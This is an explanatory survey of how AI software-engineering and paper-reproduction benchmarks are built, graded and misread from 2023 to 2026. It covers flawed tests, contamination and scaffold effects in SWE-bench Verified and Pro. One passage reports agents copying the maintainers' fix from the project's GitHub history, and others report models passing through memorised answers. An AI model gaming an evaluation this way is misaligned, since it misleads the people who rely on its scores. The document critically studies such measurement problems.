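# How to read benchmarks of AI software engineering and paper reproduction, 2023 to 2026

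## How these benchmarks work and what their scores are used to claim

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading, so that people can compare systems with each other and over time. Two kinds of benchmark bear on how far AI can take over technical work. Software engineering benchmarks consist mostly of bug reports and feature requests from real projects, which the system has to resolve by changing the project's code. In paper reproduction benchmarks, the system has to reproduce the results of published scientific papers, many of them in machine learning. Scores have risen quickly. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 2,294 problems from twelve Python projects, and the best model solved 1.96%. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had screened by hand, was 80.9%,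 according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

AI developers cite these benchmark scores in safety decisions. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) offers its benchmark as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Forecasters also base timelines on these scores, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) notes that coding results often appear in claims about AI progress.

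### From a bug report to a pass or a fail

In an invented example, a small open-source Python library for calendar arithmetic has a function called `add_months`. A user reported that adding one month to 31 January crashed the program, and said that the answer should be the last day of February. The maintainers fixed the bug long ago. A benchmark builder restores the code to the day before the fix and gives an AI system the old code and the text of the report.

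The system is now an *agent*, a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, reading each result and choosing its next step. The software around the model, called the *scaffold* (or sometimes the "harness"), supplies the tools, prompts, memory and time limit. In the calendar case, the agent searches the code for `add_months`, writes a three-line script that triggers the crash, and finds that the function tries to build the date "31 February". It changes the function to use the last valid day of the month instead, then reruns its script and runs the library's existing tests. Finally, it submits a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

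A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a model from the French company Mistral, on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% of the tasks with one and 34.9% with the other.

For grading, a program applies the patch to a clean copy of the old code and runs the *hidden tests*, automated checks that the agent does not see. In SWE-bench, some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed (31 January plus one month gives 28 February). The rest pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch (15 March plus one month still gives 15 April), which catches repairs that break something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes, and the *pass rate* is the share of tasks it solves. The projects in SWE-bench are much bigger than this example, averaging 438,000 lines of code,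 though the human repair adds or removes only about 33 lines on average.

That human repair is the *gold patch*. Benchmark builders use it to confirm that the tests fail before the repair and pass after it. The grading program never compares the agent's patch with it, so any code that passes the tests is accepted. But the tests usually came from the same people as the gold patch and may depend on its details. For example, the maintainers might put their new logic into a helper function called `last_valid_day`, which the bug report doesn't mention, and a hidden test might load that helper by name. An agent that repairs the bug inside `add_months` has done what the user wanted but still fails. An agent that fixes only the reported bug would also fail if the maintainers' change repaired month subtraction as well and the tests cover both. OpenAI found tasks with each of these faults in SWE-bench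 Verified. Tests can also accept a faulty patch. If the only new test uses 31 January, a patch that handles that date but crashes on 31 March will pass.

### Grading a rebuilt paper

Automated tests work well for bug fixes because somebody has already written down what the program should do. Reproducing a paper involves hundreds of smaller tasks, and an agent may get only some of them right, so graders use a *rubric*, a list or tree of weighted criteria.

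Suppose a paper describes a way to discard mislabelled training examples and reports that it raises an image classifier's accuracy from 71% to 76%. The agent receives the paper's text and must write all the code itself, including a script that runs the experiments. Under the procedure of Starace and colleagues, the graders first run that script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent typed into a file. They then work through the rubric, a tree whose end points are yes-or-no criteria of three kinds: the code is correct, the code ran, or the result matches the paper's.

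Suppose the rubric for the invented paper has two branches, the main experiment with weight 3 and a comparison with an older method with weight 1. Within the main experiment, correct code has weight 1, a completed run has weight 1 and the five-point gain has weight 2. The agent's code is correct and runs but doesn't produce the gain, so this branch earns 2 out of 4, or 50%. The comparison succeeds in full and earns 100%. The weighted average is (3 × 50 + 1 × 100) / 4 = 62.5%. An agent can therefore score over half on a paper without reproducing its main result, and an average of 62.5% over many papers does not mean that the agent reproduced 62.5% of them. A rubric score measures something different from a pass rate on coding tasks, even though the two look alike on a chart.

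Human experts needed tens of hours per paper to answer the yes-or-no questions, so Starace and colleagues used an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another system's work against a rubric. For each criterion, the judge receives the paper, the rubric and the most relevant files, and returns a 1 or a 0. Grading a whole submission costs about $66. Compared with human grades on five papers, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would be full agreement and random guessing scored 0.49. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were right with the share of true passes it found. That is accurate enough to be useful, but a fair number of verdicts are still wrong, and the judge may also grade the same submission differently on different days.

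### Reproduction and replication

*Reproduction* means rerunning a paper's own code on its data to obtain its reported results. The agent has to install the right versions of old software, find the right command and read the output correctly. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) collects tasks of this kind. *Replication* means rebuilding the paper's experiments from its text, without the authors' code, as in the image-classifier task. The agent has to write the software and settle whatever the paper leaves unsaid.

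Other authors use "reproduction" and "replication" differently. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, swapped its definitions of the two in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so older computing papers may have them the other way round. In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), replication also requires new data, so an agent that downloads the original dataset would not meet that standard. Starace and colleagues call running the agent's own script on a fresh machine "reproduction", although the task as a whole is replication.

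### Four claims

People use the resulting percentages to support four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one above it:

1. The agent passes these tests.
2. The agent can do tasks of this kind.
3. The agent is useful in real software work.
4. The agent can do research.

Psychologists cannot measure intelligence or personality directly, so they ask how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure, which they call its *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said. The review ends with 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, so it is better evidence about the field's habits than about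 any one coding benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a classic check. Scores on benchmarks of the same capability should rise and fall together, and they should be distinguishable from scores on benchmarks of other capabilities. If a model improves greatly on one coding benchmark but not at all on another, something besides coding ability is affecting at least one of the scores.

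A claim that an agent passes these tests is close to a plain record of what happened, but the result depends on how many attempts the agent got. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several models, including DeepSWE-preview, ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% all five times.

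To conclude that the agent can do tasks of this kind, one has to trust the grader, whether hidden tests or an LLM judge, and rule out *contamination*, the exposure of a model during training to the benchmark's tasks or solutions. The calendar library and its repair are public, so a model may have seen the gold patch during training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the gold patch or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Bean and colleagues describe a milder form, in which developers spend years choosing whichever methods raise a popular score, and the methods come to fit that benchmark in particular, even if no model has seen an answer.

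### Sampling error

Even if the tests are perfect and the model did not see the benchmark in training, a different set of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks as a random sample from a large hypothetical pool. For pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. For a pass rate of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, so the interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. For the same pass rate on 20 papers, it runs from about 62.5% to 97.5%.

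With so few items, the formula itself becomes unreliable. An agent that passed 20 out of 20 would get an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that error bars of this type are usually much too small on small benchmarks, and recommend other methods. Rubric scores are fractions, which tend to vary less than passes and fails, so 17.5 points is probably too wide for them. Starace and colleagues also argue that their 20 papers contain 8,316 separate criteria, but these add less precision than that number suggests because the criteria within a paper are not independent. If the training code never runs, for example, every result that depends on it is missing. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage.

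The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are also grouped, because they all come from twelve code repositories, but the effect is milder. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, calculates that 40 tasks from only two repositories give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

Comparing two agents is somewhat safer than relying on a single score, provided that both attempt the same tasks and the analyst compares them task by task, as Miller advises. This cancels much of the variation due to which tasks were chosen, but not the random variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, so a lead of two or three points based on one run of each agent may be noise. Few readers can judge whether it is, because only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed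 came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when top scores are so high and close together that it no longer separates systems. Faulty tests make this happen sooner. If one task in ten has a test that a correct solution can pass only by luck or memorization, an agent that solves every task without memorized answers will score about 90%, and a higher score is reason for suspicion.

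### From test tasks to real work and research

How well a benchmark score indicates an agent's usefulness in real software work depends on how well the tasks represent that work. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that came with tests. These filters made automatic grading possible, but they limited the tasks to problems that somebody had already described and that had a known solution. Developers also handle vague requests and write code that colleagues must be willing to maintain. The maintainers of the calendar library might refuse a patch that passes every hidden test because it duplicates an existing function. Coding benchmarks are still closer to real work than most other benchmarks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world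 tasks.

Doing research takes skills that neither reproduction nor replication requires. Siegel and colleagues call the ability to reproduce existing work "a necessary step" towards agents that do novel research, and a reader who takes "necessary" to mean "sufficient" will read a much larger claim into the same score. Starace and colleagues suggest that a model with a high score on their benchmark would have some real capacity for open-ended machine learning research. That may be true, but in every paper on the list, somebody else had already chosen a question worth asking and found a method that worked. In the invented example, the paper states that accuracy should rise by five points, so an agent that gets a rise of two has reason to look for a mistake. The researchers who first ran the experiment had no such number, and had to work out whether a two-point rise meant a bug in the code or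 a weak idea.

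## SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Developers solved every task in SWE-bench long ago, and anyone can look up their solutions. This causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the scores.

### Building the 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues took their tasks from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code and discuss bugs in it. They chose popular projects, such as the web framework Django and the machine learning library scikit-learn, because these tend to have better tests. They started from 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into the official version or reject.

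For each pull request that survived the filters described earlier, the researchers restored the project to its state just before the change, added only the new tests and ran them. Then they added the rest of the change and ran the tests again. A test that failed the first time and passed the second is a *fail-to-pass* test, and one that passed both times is a *pass-to-pass* test. The researchers discarded any pull request that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. In 60% of the tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the bug is fixed.

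OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a scikit-learn test that depends on the details of the gold patch. A user reported that the `copy` option in one function had no effect. An agent given this report would probably make the option work. The maintainers decided to retire it instead, and the hidden test checks for a warning message whose exact wording they settled in a discussion the agent cannot see.

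### Choosing the 500 tasks of Verified

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own, and concluded that flawed tasks made the models look weaker than they were. It had 93 developers experienced in Python screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue text underspecified the problem, and from 0 to 3 on how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated it 2 or higher on either scale. This flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including tasks with other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample. From the remaining 540 or so, it kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and drew the rest at random to form the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

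Neither scale covered the opposite fault, a test that accepts a wrong patch. A developer who noticed one could report it only in a free-text comment. The label "Verified" therefore means only that three people thought each task fair to the agent.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified with the same open-source scaffold, Agentless. Part of the increase came from Verified having a larger share of easy tasks. But OpenAI also found higher scores on Verified when it compared tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed tasks that nobody could solve from the text alone.

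### Small repairs in familiar projects

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) examined the benchmark's 500 tasks. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and five projects, including Django, account for over 80%. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

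The screeners had also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who knew the code:

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

The times are probably too low. Brand and Denain cite a small trial in which engineers repaired four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. This is weak evidence, because the trial covered only four tasks and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the projects. The size of the repairs is more certain, because changed lines can be counted. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found an average of about 17 changed lines in its own sample of gold patches from Verified.

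Solving a task typically means finding one place in a large project and changing a few lines there. Agents can often do this without reading much of the project. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), more than 80% of the tasks need edits to only one file. GPT-5 opened a single file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved, and at most three in 88%.

Brand and Denain argue that a near-perfect score would still be strong evidence of one useful skill, fixing small and medium bugs in Python projects without help. That seems right if the tests are sound and the agent works out the fix itself. But a Verified score is poor evidence of how well an agent designs new systems or works on private code that no model has seen.

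### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The famous 1.96% of October 2023 was the score of Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, working without an agent's tools. Jimenez and colleagues gave it the issue text and some files picked by a keyword search, and it had to write its patch in one go, without opening other files or running tests. In almost half of the tasks, with a medium limit on text length, the search missed every file that needed changing. Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the tasks when it was given the right files, and 5.9% when most of the irrelevant code in those files was also hidden. Much of the early failure therefore came from not finding the code that needed changing.

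| Date | Model | Setup | Task set | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | keyword search, single answer | SWE-bench | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | SWE-bench | 16% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | Verified | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| About August 2025 | best result to date | any | Verified | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | best result to date | any | Verified | 80.9% | OpenAI |

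Later in 2026 an Anthropic model reached 93.9%.

These rows differ in model, scaffold and task set at once, so not all of the rise from 2% to over 90% can be attributed to better models. Runs of one model in several scaffolds show roughly how much the scaffold matters. GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, depending on the scaffold. Brand and Denain list more such comparisons on Verified. GPT-4o solved 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% when Anthropic used a custom scaffold. DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Some of the low scores have little to do with programming. Brand and Denain saw models fail tasks because they could not call the tools in the required format.

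A good scaffold has therefore added roughly 8 to 25 points on Verified, and nearly 29 in the case of Devstral-2 described earlier. Scores have risen by more than scaffolds can explain. In July 2025, according to the SWE-bench website, a scaffold of only 100 lines of Python called mini-SWE-agent reached 65%. That was about twice what GPT-4o had scored a year before with the best open scaffold that OpenAI tried. Since mini-SWE-agent was the simpler scaffold, most of the gain must have come from the newer models, whether through better reasoning, training on similar tasks or memory of these particular ones.

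Changes in scaffold can still make scores from different years hard to compare. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which documents its own runs, records a major upgrade to the scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. The key models that Epoch AI reran after the upgrade scored significantly higher than before. Developers have also not always used the same tasks. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks when it tested GPT-5, and Anthropic left out 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because those tasks would not run reliably. Epoch AI omits 16 and calculates that this makes almost no difference in practice, though it could shift a score by 3.2 points in the worst case.

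### The audit of February 2026

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on Verified rose only six points, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. It ran its reasoning model o3 on Verified 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

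The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced details of the maintainers' code. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour that the description did not mention. A further 5.1% had other faults.

The task `pylint-4551` has a test that is too narrow. Pylint checks Python code and includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show that `a` was a string. The maintainers put their solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports before running any tests. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function with that name, the import fails and none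 of the tests in the file run. The grading program then records a failure, even if the agent's code draws the diagrams correctly.

The tests for `sympy-18199` are too wide because they cover three issues, while the task description contains only one. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the user's example, a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17, so 0⁵ and a both leave remainder 0. An agent can fix this with a short check for that case. But the maintainers' pull request also resolved two other issues and extended the function to non-prime values of p. OpenAI's models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

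### A ceiling near 84%

The audit implies a limit on what an agent could score without inside knowledge. It found faults that block correct solutions in 59.4% of 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would pass 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

Models could exceed that figure, because OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and some may be only difficult. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that reads annotations, and OpenAI concedes that some models might think of it. An agent that rewrote `nthroot_mod` thoroughly might pass the extra tests in SymPy by accident. If agents passed a fifth of the 82 tasks in such ways, the ceiling would rise to about 87%, and if they passed half, to about 92%.

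OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and faults among them could lower the ceiling, though probably not by much. O3 solved these tasks consistently, which it could hardly have done if their tests rejected most correct solutions, unless it had memorized what the tests required. If one in fifty of these tasks had an unfair test, the ceiling would drop by about 1.5 points. O3's success doesn't rule out tests that are too lenient, because o3 would have passed those tasks easily and OpenAI would have had no reason to look at them.

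Researchers also disagree about what counts as a faulty task. Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that only 5 to 10% of Verified was faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the public leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and they reached 10% by also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved. Their estimate would put the ceiling on scores between 90% and 95%.

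Both groups looked at hard tasks, so the gap between 35% and 59.4% probably comes more from how they judged the tasks than from which ones they picked. Applying the 35% rate to OpenAI's 138 tasks gives 48 faulty ones, just under 10% of the benchmark, which agrees with Brand and Denain's upper figure. Brand and Denain described their standard as deliberately strict, yet they found fewer faults. OpenAI's review deserves more weight because at least six engineers examined every task in its group, but outsiders cannot check the 82 verdicts one by one from its published account. Epoch AI has since moved towards OpenAI's view, rating the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, although its page still quotes the old estimate of 5 to 10%.

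If OpenAI's count of faulty tasks is right, a score of 93.9%, or about 470 of the 500 tasks, is hard to explain by skill alone. Even if the Anthropic model solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 52 of the 82 faulty ones, nearly two thirds. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses, and some of the reviewers' verdicts may be too harsh. But a passing patch for `pylint-4551` has to contain the name `get_annotation`, and a better engineer is not much more likely to choose that name than a mediocre one. Points above 84% are therefore weak evidence of better engineering, and an obvious alternative explanation is that models have seen the answers.

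OpenAI saw signs of this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, `django-14725`, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1. A developer working on the issue at the time could not have known this, because the parameter was added later.

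### Testing for memory

To look for such knowledge more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task in Verified, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details. It could change its instructions and questions after each reply, and could also write the opening words of the target model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might reveal them, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and OpenAI's staff read the examples they published.

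In the published examples, GPT-5.2 used a fragment of a task's description to produce a fix with the right class, method and condition. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the old code of the astronomy library Astropy. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change, including line numbers, from only a task's identifier.

OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The probe alone does not support so strong a conclusion. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so there could be ten or four hundred. The three models also differ in ability, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. A model that reproduces a patch after repeated prompting may not do so in an ordinary attempt, where the prompt doesn't mention the benchmark.

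Memorization was not an obvious problem at first. Jimenez and colleagues compared results on tasks from before 2023 with results on later ones and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, for example, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones when given the right files. But a comparison of such low scores could not have revealed much, and models have since trained on far more material.

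*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested models' familiarity with the benchmark by giving ten of them only an issue's text and the project's name, without the code, and asking which file contained the fault. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in Verified. On similar tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, the best models were right just over half the time. Accuracy was also lower on more recent issues from the twelve projects in SWE-bench. The pattern held without the tasks whose descriptions mentioned a file path.

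An experienced Django developer also knows where things are in Django, so that knowledge is not cheating in itself. The drop on newer issues from the same projects is more worrying because it suggests the models are familiar with the particular tasks. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues gave models only the code just before a repair, with no description of the bug, and asked them to continue it. The lowest-scoring model, o3-mini, exactly reproduced at least one piece of the gold patch in 11.7% of tasks, and the highest-scoring, Claude 4 Opus, did so in 31.6%. Many of these repairs are only a few lines long, so a good programmer might guess some of them from the surrounding code. The experiment had no comparison group of unfamiliar tasks to show how many could be guessed this way.

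None of this shows how many points memorization adds to a score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the projects. They reworded the issue text, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing its behavior. For instance, Django's `QuerySet` might appear to the agent as `LedgerSuite`. A translation program sat between the agent and the real project, so the same tests could grade the result.

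All models in the study did worse on the disguised tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell 14.4 points, but that figure covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. Rewording the issue had almost no effect, while the new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Agents also had to search much longer. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

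The disguise might simply make code harder to understand, since "ledger" is a misleading word for a database query. Chen and colleagues tested this by applying it to 110 tasks too new for GPT-5.4-mini to have seen. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports memory as the explanation, but only weakly, because a drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. GPT-5.1's starting score of 44.6% was also well below the 59.9% that GPT-5 Mini, an earlier and smaller model, achieved on the benchmark developers' own leaderboard for simple scaffolds, so a better setup might have given a different drop.

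Taken at face value, the experiment suggests that familiar code raised scores by 6 to 11 points for the three models that attempted the whole benchmark. That is enough to reverse the order of two leading models, but it is a small part of the rise in scores since 2024. DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved twice as many tasks in the disguised code as GPT-4o with Agentless had solved in the original code. The disguise may not remove all the benefit of memory, because a model may recognise the logic of a repair even when the names have changed.

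*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes agents on Verified that looked up the human patch in the project's GitHub change history and copied it, without needing to have memorized it. This is possible when the benchmark's copy of the project includes changes made after the bug report, because the fix is among them. Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off network access to prevent this. Without these precautions, a score may include copied answers, and only reading the agent's logs would reveal them.

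### Tests that accept wrong patches

Other faults raise scores. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues made an early attempt to count these in *SWE-Bench+* (2024) by reading the patches that GPT-4 had produced with SWE-agent. GPT-4 had passed 112 tasks in Verified, or 22.4%. The researchers judged 25 of the passing patches incorrect or incomplete, and in another 37 cases they found the solution written in the issue or in the discussion below it. Excluding both groups lowers the score to 10.0%.

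The second deduction is doubtful. Brand and Denain point out that users often suggest a fix when they report a bug, and that many projects invite them to, so an agent that follows the suggestion is doing what a developer would do. Also, according to OpenAI's description of Verified, agents see only the main text of the issue, in which case a solution later in the discussion could not have helped them. If only the 25 faulty patches are deducted, the score is 17.4%, which is still a loss of more than a fifth.

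*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests and ran them on both the gold patches and the agents' patches. When the two behaved differently, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. In one example, a user of the plotting library Seaborn wanted a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test removes values from both x and y. An agent's patch passed it, but crashed when values were missing from x alone. The study found 26 tasks in Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 wrong patches among the 584 that had passed them. The program that reads the test results also had bugs, and sometimes read a comment in the log as the name of a test. With the additional tests and the bugs fixed, the study found 169 wrong patches that had been counted as passes, and almost a quarter of the leaderboard entries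 changed rank.

An oversight in the grading also lets wrong patches pass. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the maintainers changed in their pull request, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took the passing patches of three agents and ran all of the developers' tests on them. On average 7.8% failed, which lowers the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points. They then generated tests designed to expose differences from the gold patch, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. Different behavior isn't always wrong, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong.

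Their results, extrapolated to all passing patches, suggest that about 11% were incorrect and that the three scores were about six points too high. The unfair tests that OpenAI found affect other tasks, so they do not cancel out these errors. For example, an agent can lose a point for a correct patch in Pylint and gain one for a faulty patch in Seaborn. These studies used agents from before mid-2025, and newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. If 11% of passing patches were still incorrect in February 2026, the best score at that time would be about 72% instead of 80.9% if only correct patches counted. METR also found that maintainers would refuse to merge many passing patches.

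## SWE-bench Pro and the coding benchmarks that followed it

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations for AI developers, had released Pro in September 2025. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, after an audit found that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken.

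### What Scale AI changed

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) kept the basic design of SWE-bench but changed the tasks and the descriptions given to agents.

The human-written reference patch changes only one or two lines in 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Deng and colleagues excluded such small edits from SWE-bench Pro, where the average reference patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

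SWE-bench Pro has tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, while SWE-bench Verified is all Python and largely Django. No project contributes more than 100 tasks to Pro, so an agent gains less from knowing one project well.

To reduce contamination, Deng and colleagues took public code only from projects with "copyleft" licences. These require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release that software on the same terms, which might deter companies from training on the code. The deterrent is only legal, because anyone can still download it. Scale AI also bought private code from 18 startups. The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks: 731 public ones, 276 from the startups, and 858 that Scale AI keeps secret to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public set. Unless stated otherwise, scores on Pro are for the public tasks.

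Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% of the tasks on the startups' code, compared with 22.7% on the public set, and GPT-5 solved 15.7%, compared with 25.9%. Memorization of the public projects could explain the difference, but the startups' code may also be harder. With only 276 tasks from the startups, the drop for Opus could also be due to chance.

Finally, Scale AI had people fill in what was missing from vague task descriptions, whereas OpenAI had removed vague tasks from Verified. Each task in Pro comes with a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. In the Pylint task described earlier, a list of these names would have given the agent `get_annotation`. One Pro task is to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up missing book data on Google Books. The requirements specify that if Google returns more than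 one match, the program must log a warning and skip the book.

Without these additions, scores fall sharply. Given only the problem statement, GPT-5 dropped from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. Part of the drop comes from tests that reject valid solutions for using the wrong names, and part probably comes from agents having to work out more for themselves. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. A score on Pro therefore mostly measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification, which developers often have to write first.

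### How much of the rise came from better models

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This rise overstates how much the models improved. Deng and colleagues measured the 23.3% with GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. The same model solved 41.8% at high effort and with looser limits, so about 18 of the 57 points require no new model.

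The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, tried to remove the effect of scaffolds by running every model in the same one, Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives scores of 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 56.7% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had reported 51.6% and 53.4%, so the plain scaffold did not substantially lower either model's score.

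The scores of OpenAI's models depended more on the setup. GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, while OpenAI reported 57.7%. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, solved 37.4% in Terminus-2 and 52.1% in Codex, and for GPT-5 the gap was about 25 points. A score from a uniform scaffold measures how well a model works with that set of tools. Some models may have had more training with other tools, so the comparison is not necessarily neutral.

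Scale AI's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, is less uniform because it mixes results from two scaffolds. With the older one, SWE-agent, scores rose only from 41.8% for GPT-5 to 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, each with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Scale AI ran later models in mini-SWE-agent, where GPT-5.4 reached 59.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached 61.5%, the top score on the list in October 2026. Because the models and the scaffold changed together, the leaderboard cannot show how much each contributed to the higher scores. It also lacks some of the strongest models of 2026, so 61.5% is not the most a model can achieve in a simple scaffold.

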